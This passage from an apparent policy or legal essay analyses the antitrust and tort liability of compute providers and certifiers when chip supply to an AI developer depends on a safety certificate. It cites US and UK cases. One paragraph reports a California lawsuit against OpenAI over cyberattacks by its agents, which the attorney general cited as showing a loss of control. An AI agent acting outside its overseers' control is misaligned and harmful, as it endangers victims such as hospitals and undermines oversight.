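Providers that want more certainty can ask the US Justice Department for its view of a planned agreement before they act. A law requiring every provider to demand a certificate would be safer still, because providers would then be obeying the law instead of making an agreement. California's present statutes don't require this. Under *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), a state can shield private restraints from federal competition law only if it clearly adopts them as policy and actively supervises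 them. A voluntary register of auditors doesn't meet either condition for a refusal to supply chips.

### Liability for a false certificate

Suppose Tarn's certifier passes it by mistake, a thief copies the model's weights, and somebody uses the model to attack a hospital. The hospital might sue Tarn, the certifier and the compute provider. No known reported decision deals with this situation, so what follows is inferred from other kinds of case. Courts may soon rule on the liability of developers, at least. In November California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

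The provider has a good argument that it isn't responsible for what others do with its product. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by offering the attackers' organisation the same services as everyone else. The provider's position is somewhat weaker than theirs, because it supplies a few customers under individual contracts and could know much more about each. *Taamneh* also concerned a federal law on terrorism, whereas the hospital would probably sue for negligence under state law.

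A safety condition could increase the provider's risk of liability. American courts sometimes hold a company liable if it takes on a task meant to protect other people and does it carelessly. The victim usually has to show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the company took over someone else's duty, or that someone relied on the company to do the task. California's Supreme Court applied these limits strictly in *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), when it rejected claims against Dow Chemical over its research on the silicone later used in breast implants.

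A provider that accepted a valid certificate in good faith would probably have done what it undertook to do. It would be much more exposed to liability if it saw a suspension on the register and kept the chips running. Some providers might therefore choose not to ask for certificates, unless a law protects those that check them properly.

Whether the certifier owes the provider a duty depends on the jurisdiction and on what the certificate says. California's leading case is *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), in which investors sued the accountants of a failed computer company. The court held that only an auditor's client can sue the auditor for ordinary negligence. Others can sue over a careless false statement if the auditor meant to influence them in a particular transaction. A certificate that Tarn needs for one provider's chips seems to fit this exception, and the parties could remove most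 of the doubt by naming the provider in the certificate. New York's courts generally require clearer evidence of a link between the auditor and whoever relied on its work.

Even if the provider can sue the certifier, it may have few losses to recover. It earns rent from a false pass, and it suffers a loss only if a victim wins damages from it or the theft harms its own business. A duty to the provider alone would therefore barely raise L, the certifier's loss from discovery. Adding a duty to victims would raise L much more.

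Courts disagree about whether victims can sue a certifier. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. But she had relied on the seal, whereas a hospital would never have seen Tarn's certificate. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor from a ship classification society let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs. The ship sank, and Britain's highest court held that the society owed no duty of care to the owners of the cargo. The French and German decisions on TÜV Rheinland also differ.

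A scheme owner could act before courts resolve this. It could extend the minimum liability suggested after the Heartland case to cover victims as well as the provider, and require certifiers to carry insurance for it. The amount would have to be high enough to matter but low enough for insurers to cover.

### A developer refused by mistake

A wrong refusal would probably lead to a lawsuit sooner than a false pass, because Tarn would know about the refusal at once. If the provider stopped the chips while the certificate was valid, Tarn could sue the provider for breach of contract. If the provider stopped them because the certifier had carelessly refused or suspended the certificate, the provider would have followed the contract, and Tarn would have to claim against the certifier.

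That claim could be worth little. If the certifier had capped its liability at its fee, as Trustwave did, and the fee was $1 million, Tarn could recover about 1.4% of the $72 million in rent for thirty idle days. Without a cap, a certifier that faced a $72 million claim for wrongly refusing a client and a smaller one for wrongly passing it would have a reason to pass it. The scheme should set liability for both mistakes so that it doesn't favor passing clients, and rely on fast appeals to keep the losses from wrong refusals small.

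Tarn might also argue that the provider used the certificate as a pretext to hold back a rival. Tarn would struggle to win if the provider had acted alone and applied the same rule to every customer. *Aspen Skiing* (1985) allows a claim against a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement with a competitor for no good business reason, but the Supreme Court has since described that case as near the limit of liability. Evidence that several providers had coordinated, or that one had influenced the certifier, would greatly strengthen Tarn's case.

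Another California doctrine could help Tarn. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life* (2000), an insurer dropped a doctor from its list of preferred physicians without giving reasons. The state's Supreme Court held that an insurer powerful enough to damage a doctor's career this way must give him a fair hearing, even though the contract let either side end it at will. Tarn could argue that a hyperscaler has similar power over a developer. A court might answer that the doctrine protects individuals and members of professions, not a company that negotiated a $293 million contract through lawyers. Tarn would do better to insist on reasons, a deadline and an independent arbitrator before it signs.
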